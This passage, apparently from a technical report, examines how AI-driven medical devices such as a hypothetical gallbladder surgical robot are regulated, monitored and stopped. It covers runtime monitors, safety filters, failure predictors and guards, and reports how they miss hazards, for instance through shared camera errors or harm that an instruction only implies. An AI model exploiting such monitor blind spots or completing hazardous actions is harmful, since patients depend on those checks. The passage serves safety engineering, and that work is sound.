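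### The foundation model as software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 has a category for components that somebody else developed for general use, or that lack adequate development records: software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, argue that a third-party model belongs in it, whether the maker builds the model into the program, loads it as data or calls it as an online service. The maker then has to do the following:

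- specify what the component must do, how fast, and on what hardware;
- check that the rest of the system gives it what it needs;
- consider how its failures could lead to harm;
- review the faults that its developer publishes;
- record exactly which version is in the device, and assess every change to it.

The maker of the gallbladder device can write the specification and test the model against it, but probably cannot obtain a useful list of the model's faults. The developer of an operating system can publish a list of known bugs, each with a version number and a fix. The developer of a general-purpose model may publish benchmark scores and broad warnings, but has no reason to know that the model confuses two ducts under yellow fat.

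Stirbu and colleagues also want the developer to document at least the input data, the algorithm's design and its output decisions in enough detail for the maker to control the risks. A developer that regards its training data as a trade secret won't give the maker this documentation, though it might give some of it to the FDA through the confidential master file described earlier.

Team-NB's sample procedure for choosing suppliers is stricter. It automatically classifies the supplier of any class B or C component as critical and requires the maker to audit that supplier, on site or by questionnaire. If the supplier fails the maker's criteria, the maker cannot use the component. A small device company has little power to make a large AI developer answer such a questionnaire.

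SOUP status is attractive because, as Team-NB notes, it removes the duties of detailed design and coding, which include the parts of the standard that fit a neural network worst. But in Team-NB's view, a maker who changes third-party source code must treat the result as its own software. If the same rule applies to weights, which Team-NB did not discuss, a model that the maker has trained on gallbladder operations would no longer be SOUP. IEC's amendment also prevents the maker from declaring a complete medical software system to be SOUP.

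The maker has further duties if the model runs on a supplier's servers. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) notes that a maker who treats a cloud platform as SOUP must meet all the SOUP requirements for it, and that the documentation must state who is responsible for what. For the gallbladder device, a hosted model would also add network delay to images that are already half a second old on average. The maker should run its own copy in the operating room.

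### What segregation can and cannot do

Segregation means separating software components so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. For class C software, the maker must identify any segregation that risk control depends on and explain how it will work. The separation can be physical, with separate processors, or logical, with separate areas of memory on one processor.

The gallbladder device could run the model on one computer and a small checking program on another. The checker would enforce the speed limit and keep the scissors locked until sensors confirmed the clips. It would stay in class C but be short enough for engineers to specify, read and test line by line. If the checker made every remaining risk from the model acceptable or non-serious, the maker could argue that the model's own software system belongs in a lower class, which does not require a detailed design.

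That argument fails for the worst hazard, a slow, smooth and well-placed clip on the common bile duct. A checker needs no knowledge of anatomy to catch a tip that moves too fast, but it would have to tell the ducts apart to catch this clip, and that is the task that made a learned model necessary. A second network used as the checker would have no meaningful detailed design either. The argument works better for an insulin pump, where a simple cap on the dose limits the harm.

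Segregation can also fail for ordinary engineering reasons. In an example from the Johner Institute, one component computes a radiation dose and another checks it. The check protects against arithmetic errors, but not if the first component can send a value that crashes the second. Two programs on one processor may share memory, and one may use so much computing time that the other responds late. A programmer may later add a shortcut between components that the approved design kept apart.

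The maker therefore has to try to break the separation. Engineers could overload the model's computer, send malformed target positions and unplug the link during a movement, then test whether the checker still stops the arm in time. The Johner Institute reports that makers regularly omit such tests. Passing them would not prevent errors caused by both computers relying on the same misleading image.

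A lower safety class reduces paperwork but does not make the software less dangerous. The Johner Institute recommends working to class C throughout and describes the standard as the "lower limit of non-professionalism". Segregation helps the safety case because it lets a few important claims rest on software that engineers can examine completely.

### New standards are late

A second edition of IEC 62304 will not settle these questions soon. An earlier attempt was withdrawn around the start of 2022. The Johner Institute reports that the committee received almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft. The institute expects no final draft before 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029.

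The 2025 draft would replace the three classes with two levels, as NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains. Level I corresponds roughly to class A, and level II to classes B and C. The draft also contained planning for AI development. By July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a working draft had moved the AI material into an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. If that change survives, the new edition will include advice for makers about learned weights but still won't define a unit for them.

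Other projects deal with AI more directly. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists a draft standard, IEC 63450. The German standards body invited comments on the draft until 24 September 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device* lists an IEC project on a process for evaluating such devices. A testing standard would probably help the gallbladder device more than another documentation standard, because the device's main weakness is a lack of evidence about how it behaves.

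Functional safety, which covers automatic protection in machinery, vehicles and industrial plants, has a similar gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses methods but sets no requirements, so a maker cannot claim compliance with it as proof of safety.

### Three ways the model can change

IEC 62304 requires the effects of every change to be assessed. Team-NB applies this even to refactoring (tidying code without altering what it does), which needs a formal change request once integration and testing have begun.

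Retraining, the most obvious change to a model, can alter any of its weights, so the maker has to assume that any behaviour may have changed, including behaviour unrelated to the new data.

A designer might want to change the command "clip the cystic duct" in a prompt to "place clips on the cystic duct" to match the button on the screen. A rewording this small noticeably lowered one model's success rate in the simulated surgical tasks described earlier. The text of each command therefore needs a version number and the same regression tests as new weights. An easier solution is to change the button's label but keep sending the model the same text.

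The third change happens when a supplier replaces a hosted model but keeps the same name. The maker's records still look correct, but its tests were run on the old model. A maker with its own copy can prevent this by storing a checksum, a short number computed from the whole weights file, and comparing it each time the device starts. With a hosted model, the maker needs a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. It could also run the model on a set of, say, 100 reference images every morning, with fixed random starting numbers, and compare the outputs with stored ones. A mismatch would reveal a change, but the model could still have changed even if all the outputs matched.

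### How a predetermined change control plan works

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. A 2022 law created an exception for changes made under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has authorised. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the August 2025 version covers the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans through all three.

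FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications specifies each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and install the change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the change and explains how the maker will control the risks.

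The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The final test data must be kept entirely out of training, and the FDA generally wants them to come from different hospitals. The guidance also covers devices that retrain automatically, but it is hard to see what benefit would justify unreviewed updates to a device that cuts ducts.

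Baumhardt (2025) reports in *Small Change* that changes made under a PCCP must stay within the device's intended use, and that the FDA wants a limited number of them, each described specifically. A PCCP therefore does not permit general improvement. The FDA encourages makers of high-risk devices to discuss a proposed plan with the agency before submitting it.

This arrangement is harder to apply to a retrained general-purpose model because the maker can specify the training but not the behaviour it produces. "Add 300 demonstrations on short cystic ducts" is a specific change to the data, but its effect on how the model handles inflamed tissue or unusual arteries is unknown until someone tests it. The FDA's 2023 draft also expected the impact assessment to discuss how each modification affects the others and their combined effect, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023).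 An engineer can often analyse a new alarm and a new screen layout separately, but two rounds of training change the same weights, so only a test of the combined result shows how they interact.

Replacing the underlying foundation model is much harder to plan for. The new model may have a different structure, unknown training data and abilities that the old one lacked. The maker can't describe such a change specifically before the supplier has built the model. A plan for the gallbladder device should exclude this change, and the maker should accept that a new foundation model needs a new submission.

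This makes PCCPs less useful for foundation models than their supporters might wish, because much of the appeal of a general-purpose model is that its supplier keeps improving it. Staying on an old version has drawbacks, but they are easier to bound than the risks of switching to an unfamiliar one.

### One update to the gallbladder device

Suppose hospital records show that version 1.0 often misplaces the third clip on short cystic ducts. Short ducts are within the operating envelope, so a correction would stay within the intended use. The authorised PCCP allows the maker to add demonstrations of the same task, recorded with the same robot and endoscope. Training may change only the decoder, which generates the movements, and not the vision-language model. The rabbit experiments support this limit, because dangerous strain in simulation increased as more of the image network was allowed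 to change.

The maker first stores version 1.0's weights, command texts, program libraries, training data and settings, so that it can rebuild that version exactly and compare the update with it. It then trains version 1.1 on the old demonstrations plus 300 new ones.

The maker then runs regression tests. Both versions process 2,000 recorded scenes, ten times each with different random starting numbers, and a scene counts as wrong if any of the ten runs proposes a bad clip. Suppose version 1.0 gets 40 scenes wrong and version 1.1 gets 30, having corrected 25 of the old errors and made 15 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. Surgeons should examine all 15 new errors, because one proposal to clip the common bile duct is more serious than several to place a clip a millimetre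 too high.

Recorded scenes can't show how the model responds to its own movements, so the maker also has both versions clip and cut animal tissue. The release criteria, which the PCCP fixed before training began, might be:

- no scene in which version 1.1 proposes the common bile duct and version 1.0 did not;
- fewer errors on short ducts, and no increase beyond a stated margin on any other kind of anatomy;
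- at most 3 misplaced clips in 300 on tissue, none of them on the wrong structure;
- a new chunk of movement within 100 milliseconds every time.

If version 1.1 fails a criterion, the maker cannot relax that criterion and still rely on the plan. The maker also shouldn't train 20 more candidates and release the one that does best on the same 2,000 scenes, because that candidate may have scored best by chance. Each release needs some new test scenes and a comparison with version 1.0 as well as the previous version. If each update is allowed to raise the rate of wrong-tube proposals by 0.2 percentage points, five updates could raise it from 1% to 2% without any of them failing a comparison with the previous version.

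Version 1.1 then goes to a few hospitals, and each robot keeps a copy of version 1.0. Staff can restore the old version between operations but never during one. This rollback needs its own test, since version 1.0 may not work with an endoscope or program library that the maker introduced later. Restoring version 1.0 also brings back the fault with short ducts, so the maker has to tell surgeons that the old limitation applies again.

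### Monitoring and withdrawal

The maker sets these thresholds for the first 200 operations with version 1.1:

| Event | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A clip or cut on the common bile duct | 1 | All hospitals stop using the device until surgeons have reviewed the recording |
| The surgeon rejects a proposal on the wrong tube | 4 operations | All hospitals return to version 1.0 |
| The independent checker blocks a movement | Twice the rate of version 1.0 | All hospitals return to version 1.0 |
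| The checksum does not match | 1 robot | That robot stays locked |

Injuries alone are too rare to guide the decision. At the reference rate of 0.3%, there is a 45% chance of at least one bile duct injury in 200 operations, even if the device makes surgery no more dangerous. One injury is therefore weak evidence about the rate, but it justifies a pause because the recording may reveal a cause that will recur.

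Rejected proposals are more frequent. If version 1.0 proposed the wrong tube in 1% of operations and surgeons rejected the proposal every time, the maker would expect two rejections in 200 operations. With a threshold of four rejections, an equally good version 1.1 would trigger a false alarm about 14% of the time. If version 1.1 were twice as bad, the maker would detect the problem only about 57% of the time. Raising the threshold to six would reduce false alarms to about 2%, but also reduce the chance of detecting the worse version to 21%. The lower threshold is better because a false alarm only returns hospitals to a version they already know.

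The rejection count depends on surgeons noticing the model's errors. If they start to approve proposals out of habit, rejections could fall even as the model gets worse. Independent surgeons should therefore review all the rejected proposals and a random sample of the approved ones. If they find wrong tubes that the operating surgeons approved, the maker should withdraw the version, whatever the rejection count.

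Someone also has to do this work year after year. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". The PCCP for the gallbladder device should therefore name the people who watch each threshold and give them the authority to stop use of the device without the sales department's approval.

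## Runtime monitors and hard limits on motion and dose

Withdrawing a faulty version of the model protects future patients, but a patient already on the table needs a runtime monitor to catch a bad command in the fraction of a second before the instrument carries it out. The monitor is separate from the learned controller. It checks the controller's inputs, outputs or effects during use and can block or replace them. One example is the small checking program that keeps the scissors locked until sensors confirm the clips are in place.

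### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed it so that they could try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which does the task well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
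- a fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify;
- a monitor, which applies a switching rule to select the controller that drives the machine.

The fallback controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. In the gallbladder device, the fallback controller would not need to recognise a duct. It might only stop the instrument and hold it still, although holding still is not always safe.

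One cycle of the device would run as follows:

1. The VLA outputs its next target positions.
2. The monitor reads the joint sensors and computes where the next target would take the instrument tip, and at what speed.
3. It computes whether the fallback controller could still stop the tip outside the forbidden margin from there.
4. If so, the target goes on to the low-level controller. If not, the monitor discards the whole chunk and the fallback controller takes over.

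The third step contains the switching rule, which requires the monitor to switch while the fallback can still stop the tip before it crosses the margin. Suppose the fallback takes 20 milliseconds to act and then brakes at 50 millimetres per second squared. From the full speed of 5 millimetres per second, the tip travels 0.1 millimetres before braking starts and 0.25 millimetres during braking, so the monitor must switch at least 0.35 millimetres before the margin. For more complicated machines, engineers use reachability analysis, which computes all the states the machine could reach over the next moments.

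Simplex limits the model to situations where the fallback has a proven safe response. If engineers have verified the braking only for an empty instrument, the monitor has to switch to the fallback as soon as the instrument holds tissue. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers and computing during operation which states each can handle. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. It also protected the robot from the errors of a controller trained by imitating demonstrations, as most VLAs are.

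### A filter that corrects the command

A safety filter changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe, whereas Simplex discards the command. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the control barrier function, the usual mathematical tool for such filters.

The engineer chooses a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is positive where the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

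d*h*/d*t* + *αh* ≥ 0,

where *α* is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of *h* in place of *αh*.) The condition lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it can never fall below *h*₀e^(−*αt*), which stays above zero for ever, so the machine never crosses the boundary.

For the gallbladder device, let *d* be the distance in millimetres from the instrument tip to the common bile duct. The tip must stay 2 millimetres away, so *h* = *d* − 2. If the duct is still, *h* shrinks exactly as fast as the tip approaches, and the condition becomes

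approach speed ≤ *α*(*d* − 2).

With *α* = 2 per second, the filter slows the tip like this:

| Distance to the duct | *h* | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 4 | 8 mm/s, so the device's own limit of 5 mm/s applies |
| 4 mm | 2 | 4 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 1 | 2 mm/s |
| 2.5 mm | 0.5 | 1 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 | 0 |

The limit applies only to movement towards the duct. Let *u* be the velocity the model requests and *n* an arrow of length 1 that points directly away from the duct. If *n*·*u* + *αh* is zero or more, the filter passes *u* on unchanged. Otherwise it sends

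*u* − (*n*·*u* + *αh*) *n*,

which is the permitted velocity closest to the one requested. Suppose the tip is 3 millimetres from the duct and the model requests 4 millimetres a second towards it and 3 sideways. Then *n*·*u* + *αh* = −4 + 2 = −2, so the filter adds 2 millimetres a second away from the duct. The tip now approaches at 2 millimetres a second and still moves sideways at 3.

This check is fast enough for the 2-millimetre margin because it takes one line of arithmetic and can run hundreds of times a second while the VLA is still computing its next chunk. But the proof holds only if *d* is correct. The joint sensors give the tip's current position, while the duct's position comes from image analysis and is slightly out of date. If that analysis can be wrong by 1 millimetre, and the duct can move another 0.5 millimetres before the next result, the filter has to use *h* = *d* − 3.5.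 In a patient with a short cystic duct, the larger margin may leave no room for three clips.

*SSP* (2026) applies a barrier function to a learned surgical controller. It uses a second network to predict how the system will move, and automatically shrinks the safe region where that network's predictions have larger errors. This is sensible, but it makes the guarantee depend on a learned estimate of error.

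Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth. Limits can also conflict. If the duct moves towards the tip while an artery lies just behind the tip, there may be no velocity that satisfies both. The device then needs a Simplex fallback as well as a filter.

### Regions, forces and doses

Surgical robots used virtual fixtures before they used barrier functions. A virtual fixture is a software rule that either guides a tool along a path or keeps it out of a region. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025), which is about removing early tumours from the gut lining, points out that fixtures lack formal guarantees. For example, a fixture that reacts only when the tool touches the boundary can let a fast tool overshoot. The paper therefore uses a type of barrier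 function that needs no detailed model of the robot's mechanics but does need a low-level controller that tracks velocities reliably.

The boundary can surround the robot's range of motion instead of an organ. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) keeps the robot inside an egg-shaped region while it pulls a needle through tissue, so it cannot tug hard enough to cause a tear. This limit backs up a separate detector of unfamiliar images. If the detector misses one, the controller may choose a poor movement, but the movement stays small.

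A force limit can use the same formula. Suppose the instrument may press with at most 2 newtons, so *h* is 2 minus the measured force. Suppose also that the force rises by 0.5 newtons for each millimetre the instrument advances. With *α* = 2, the instrument may advance at 4 millimetres a second when the force is 1 newton, but only at 0.8 when it is 1.8 newtons. Scarred tissue is stiffer, so the force would rise faster than planned and could exceed the limit if the sensor is slow. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) cites earlier work that used such filters to limit forces in robotic surgery.

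The simple pump described earlier capped the dose at 3 units an hour, which limits the harm from one bad hour. But insulin keeps working for hours, so doses add up. Suppose the body uses up 40% of the active insulin per hour. The basal rate of 1 unit an hour then keeps 2.5 units active. If a foundation model took over the dosing and ran the pump at its cap all night, the active amount would climb towards 7.5 units.

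A second limit could hold the active amount *I* to 5 units, with *h* = 5 − *I* and *α* = 1 per hour. The condition becomes

insulin rate ≤ 0.4*I* + (5 − *I*).

With 2 units active, the formula allows 3.8 units an hour, so the old cap of 3 applies. With 4 units active it allows 2.6, and with 5 it allows 2.0, which only replaces what the body uses up. Engineers can prove that the pump will stay within both limits whatever the model outputs, but not that 5 units is safe for a patient who has skipped dinner, because that depends on the patient.

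### A permitted movement to the wrong duct

These limits give a safety case some of its strongest evidence, because the proof covers every possible command and does not depend on how the VLA works, so it still holds if the manufacturer replaces the model.

None of this stops the device from clipping the wrong duct, since a slow, gentle clip at the approved place breaks no limit on speed, force or position. The region limit can even make things worse, because it protects whichever tube the image analysis labels "common bile duct". If the analysis swaps the labels, the limit would steer the clip applier away from the correct tube.

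The same movement can be safe or harmful depending on what it acts on. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLAs take account of this, using pairs of household scenes that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hot stove. They trained four VLAs on the safe versions only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the harmful ones.

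The same happened on a real robot arm, in tests that used harmless stand-ins such as a mannequin for a baby. Across five kinds of task, with 100 trials per instruction, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe versions and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. A model's skill at a movement is therefore weak evidence that it will apply the movement to the right thing. Nearly all of the gallbladder device's demonstrations were on the correct tube, so they also provide little evidence about whether it would avoid the wrong one.

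Chen and colleagues also trained the VLA on examples of refusal, which cut hazardous completions on the real robot from 39.6% to 0.4%. In simulation, however, the remaining failures clustered in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions looked almost alike. Refusal training would therefore probably help least with two bile ducts under fat, the case where the gallbladder device most needs it.

### Guards that check the meaning

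A maker could add a second model that checks whether the action makes sense. Chen and colleagues tested a general vision-language model in this role. It received the image and the instruction, and could replace the robot's action with a command to hold still. Across seven kinds of hazard, it caught an average of 77% of the hazardous scenes and wrongly flagged an average of 10% of the safe ones.

The guard's detection rate varied widely by type of hazard. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. A maker could likewise report that its guard caught 77% of surgical hazards overall, even if it never caught a mislabelled duct. The safety case therefore needs a separate figure for each hazard in the list.

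Guards that read only the instruction do worse. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave robots ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful purposes, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick, and varied how openly the instruction stated the harm. One VLA, π0.5, completed about 95% of the tasks at every level. Three text guards caught 92% to 98% of the requests that stated the harm bluntly but at most 6% of those that only implied it, although human readers recognised the intent in 82% of a sample. With two of the guards, 95% of the runs with implied harm ended with the task done and no warning.

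Karne and Balaji then reset the guards' thresholds using harmless robot instructions. To stop more than half of the implied-harm runs, most guards had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions. Another VLA completed none of the harmful requests, but only because it could not handle the extra sentence that gave a reason. It also failed every harmless request that included one.

The main danger with the gallbladder device lies in the patient's anatomy, rather than in a surgeon who wants to do harm. A text guard cannot detect this danger because the words "clip the cystic duct" are harmless in every operation. Text screening would also add little to the device's list of fixed commands.

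The timing of the check also matters. Chen and colleagues recorded both whether the robot finished and when it reached the point just before irreversible harm. When the task was to push an object into a power socket, one VLA reached that point in 80% of the hazardous runs. The gallbladder device reaches the equivalent point when its open jaws surround a tube. It could always pause there for a second or two, so that a slow but thorough check would have time to finish before the clip closes.

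### Monitors that learn to predict failure

Researchers have also built monitors that estimate whether a VLA is about to fail. Some measure how far the current image is from the training data. Others measure how much the model's proposed movements differ from one another, as Su and colleagues did to decide when their robot should take new images. A third kind reads the VLA's internal activations.

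*SAFE* (2025) belongs to the third kind. It found that when a VLA was failing, the model's internal activations tended to fall in the same region, even across different tasks. A small network was trained to turn those activations into a failure score. On simulated tasks the network had not been trained on, a failed run scored higher than a successful one in about 77% to 78% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

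Conformal prediction is a common way to set a threshold for a score. In the simplest version, the maker records the highest score from each of, say, 99 successful runs and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most 5%, it sets the threshold at the 95th score. A new successful run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the threshold. The method needs at least 19 recorded runs to guarantee a 5% limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during the run, because scores change as a task goes on.

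*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only successful runs under conditions like those in the recordings. A new endoscope or an unusual patient can void it. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never gave an alarm would satisfy it.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured both kinds of error in simulated household tasks. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake itself. With a threshold set for 20% false alarms, their monitor had these average rates:

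| Tasks | Failures caught in time | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the monitor's training data | 73% | 19% |
| New to the monitor | 62% | 37% |

They also used a stricter method that limits missed failures and false alarms together, and gives no threshold if the data cannot support both limits. With false alarms limited to 10%, the method gave no threshold for any of the detection rates they tried. This result is useful for a safety case because the maker learns before release that the monitor is not good enough.

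In their largest set of simulated tasks, acting on the wrong object accounted for 37% of failures, more than any other category. The movement can look normal in such a failure, so a monitor that checks for hesitation or clumsiness may miss a smooth approach to the wrong duct.

The rule for combining two detectors affects both how many failures they miss and how many false alarms they give. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the image is unfamiliar and the proposed actions are uncertain. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two detectors fires. Suppose each detector catches 80% of failures, gives false alarms in 10% of successful runs, and errs independently of the other. Requiring both to fire catches 64% of failures and gives false alarms in 1% of successful runs. Accepting either catches 96% but gives false alarms in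 19%. For an irreversible cut, accepting either looks better, but only if the surgical team can tolerate the false alarms.

### What a shared camera does to the numbers

Suppose the model sends an unsafe command in 1 of every 200 operations. If a monitor catches 90% of these commands, one gets through in 1 of every 2,000 operations, before accounting for any the surgeon catches. This estimate holds only if the monitor performs as well on the model's actual errors as it did in the test that produced the 90% figure.

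A monitor that uses the same camera as the model probably won't catch 90% of unsafe commands. Suppose that of every eight unsafe commands, five come from misleading images, such as those where fat covers the junction of the ducts, and three from other causes. The monitor still catches 90% of the three, but only 10% of the five, because the misleading images also affect the monitor. It therefore catches 3.2 of the eight, or 40%, and unsafe commands get through in 1 operation in 333. That rate alone equals the 0.3% reference rate for bile duct injury in the whole operation.

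Adding a second monitor helps much less than it seems to if it uses the same images:

| Monitors | Operations in which an unsafe command gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 |
| One that catches 90% of every kind of error | 1 in 2,000 |
| One on the model's camera | 1 in 333 |
| Two on the model's camera | 1 in 392 |
| One on the model's camera and one that uses fluorescent dye and catches 80% of what is left | 1 in 1,667 |

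Even the fourth row assumes that the two monitors err independently on each kind of image. A maker who multiplied two rates of 90% would claim 1 in 20,000, about 50 times better than the real figure. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise notes that, in computing generally, duplicate parts can still share faults, which are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap. The dye therefore adds more than a second network would, though it can also fail, for example if thick fat blocks the light.

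The maker has to measure the monitor's catch rate, like the surgeon's miss rate, on scenes in which the model actually chose the wrong tube. A catch rate measured on random test images, or on faults that engineers inserted, covers a different set of errors and would support the 1 in 2,000 figure only by luck.

### What false alarms cost

Unsafe commands are rare, so most alarms will be false even with a decent monitor. If *p* is the share of operations with an unsafe command, the chance that an alarm is real is

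*p* × catch rate / (*p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate).

In the household simulations, more than half of all runs failed, and about 85% of the alarms on familiar tasks were real. With the same 73% detection rate and 19% false-alarm rate, but only 1 unsafe command in 200 operations, just 1.9% of alarms would be real. The surgeon would see about 52 false alarms for every real one.

More frequent checks make a false alarm more likely during an operation. If clipping and cutting takes five minutes and the monitor checks one chunk a second, it makes 300 checks. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check would interrupt 26% of operations. The maker should therefore state the false alarm rate per operation.

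Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when it is worth acting on an alarm. They saved the state of simulated robots at many points, then replayed each run from there with different responses. When the response was to stop and start again, even a monitor that identified every failure immediately had to keep false alarms below 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, or needless restarts would take more time than it saved. One monitor modelled on SAFE, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on new tasks.

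Alarms also tended to come late. For one VLA, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any point at which the robot still had a good chance of success if left to continue. In such recoverable runs, more than half of each monitor's alarms came after the last of these points, although alarms at random times often did no better.

The 2.0% to 3.3% limit does not apply to surgery, because every failure in these simulations was a robot running out of time, and missing one did little harm. If unsafe commands occur in 1 operation in 200 and a bile duct injury counts as 100 times worse than a needless stop, a monitor that catches 40% of those commands is worth having up to a false alarm rate of about 20%. But this calculation assumes that the surgeon takes every alarm seriously, and a surgeon who has dismissed 52 false alarms is likely to dismiss the real one too.

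The penalty for acting on an alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the restart with a short routine in which the robot froze, backed off and tried again, that penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor clearly did better than leaving the robot alone in the two main tests. For the gallbladder device, a learned monitor could trigger a brief pause and a second look at the anatomy. A hard limit on speed or force should rarely be triggered by mistake, so a breach could stop the instrument outright.

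## Stopping the device and handing control to a clinician

When a monitor rejects the model's command, the device has to do something else, and switching off can be the most dangerous choice. It depends on what the machine is doing at that moment:

- A surgical arm with empty jaws is moving through open space. It can stop and hold its position for several minutes without harming the patient.
- An arm has half closed a clip on a bleeding artery. If the motors lose power, the jaws may relax and the clip may slip off. If the arm freezes, the artery keeps bleeding through the half-closed clip, and each breath pulls it against a rigid instrument.
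- A ventilator is breathing for a patient who cannot. If it stops, the patient may suffer brain damage within minutes.

A safe state is a condition that the device can enter after a fault without putting the patient at further risk. The arm with empty jaws has an obvious safe state. The ventilator's safe state is to keep running in a simpler mode. The arm with the clip may have no fully safe state, only a least harmful one.

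### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

| Stop | What happens | Where it suits a surgical arm | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The motors lose power at once | A motor that moves without a command | The arm may coast or sag unless brakes catch it, and the grip may relax |
| Category 1 | The motors brake the arm, then lose power | Empty jaws, on an arm with mechanical brakes | Nothing maintains the grip |
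| Category 2 | The motors brake the arm and keep their power | Jaws that hold tissue or a clip | A faulty motor or controller can move again |

A single stop button that always cuts the power would therefore be wrong when a clip is half closed, and one that always holds position would be wrong for a runaway motor, because the hold command passes through the part that has failed. The gallbladder device could instead have a pause pedal under the surgeon's foot for a category 2 stop and a separate emergency switch for a category 0 stop. Someone in a hurry might use the wrong control, so the maker has to test for that too.

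### A safe state for each phase

The right stop changes during the task, sometimes within a second. The maker can work it out in advance:

1. Divide the task into phases, with a new phase wherever the effect of stopping changes.
2. List what the device could do in each phase: lose power, hold its position, hold its grip, let go, finish the action or back away.
3. For each option, work out the patient's condition after a second, a minute and ten minutes, allowing for breathing and bleeding.
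4. Rule out the options that the fault itself has made impossible. A device that has lost its camera image cannot safely back away.
5. Choose the least harmful option that remains, name the person who acts next, and measure how long the state stays safe.

For the gallbladder device, the result might look like this:

| Phase | Safe state | What the surgeon does next |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching, jaws empty | Brake and hold position | Restart or withdraw the instrument |
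| Jaws open around a tube | Hold the jaws open and let the arm give way to gentle pulls | Check the tube, then continue or withdraw |
| Clip half closed | Hold the grip at its present force | Choose to finish closing or to release |
| Clips closed, before the cut | Open the empty applier and hold position | Inspect the clips |
| Scissors partly closed | Stop the blades and hold them still | Choose to finish the cut or to open the blades |

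Stopping the device with a surgical clip half closed is difficult because the right next action depends on where the clip is. Closing it fully stops the bleeding if it is on the cystic artery, but worsens the injury if it is on the common bile duct. A monitor that has just rejected the model's command cannot choose between these actions any more reliably than the model can. The device can only limit the harm while the surgeon decides, and the maker should record the remaining risk in the safety case.

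### Fallback modes in closed-loop devices

Makers of ventilators and automatic drug pumps have dealt with this problem for longer than makers of surgical robots. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives recommendations for such closed-loop devices. The matching international standard, IEC 60601-1-10 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2020), explicitly includes controllers built from neural networks but excludes any controller whose feedback does not come from the patient.

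Both documents would cover a foundation model that ran a ventilator. They probably don't cover the gallbladder device, because it controls an instrument and not a quantity such as blood glucose or oxygen. The FDA guidance is not binding, and it leaves specific advice on machine learning to discussions between the maker and the agency. Its treatment of handover is still the most useful example available for the gallbladder device.

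The guidance describes three points at which a device and its user must exchange information. Entrance criteria cover the information the device must have about the patient, itself and its surroundings before automatic control begins. Exit criteria cover the information it must give the user when automatic control ends. A fallback mode is the state the device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally.

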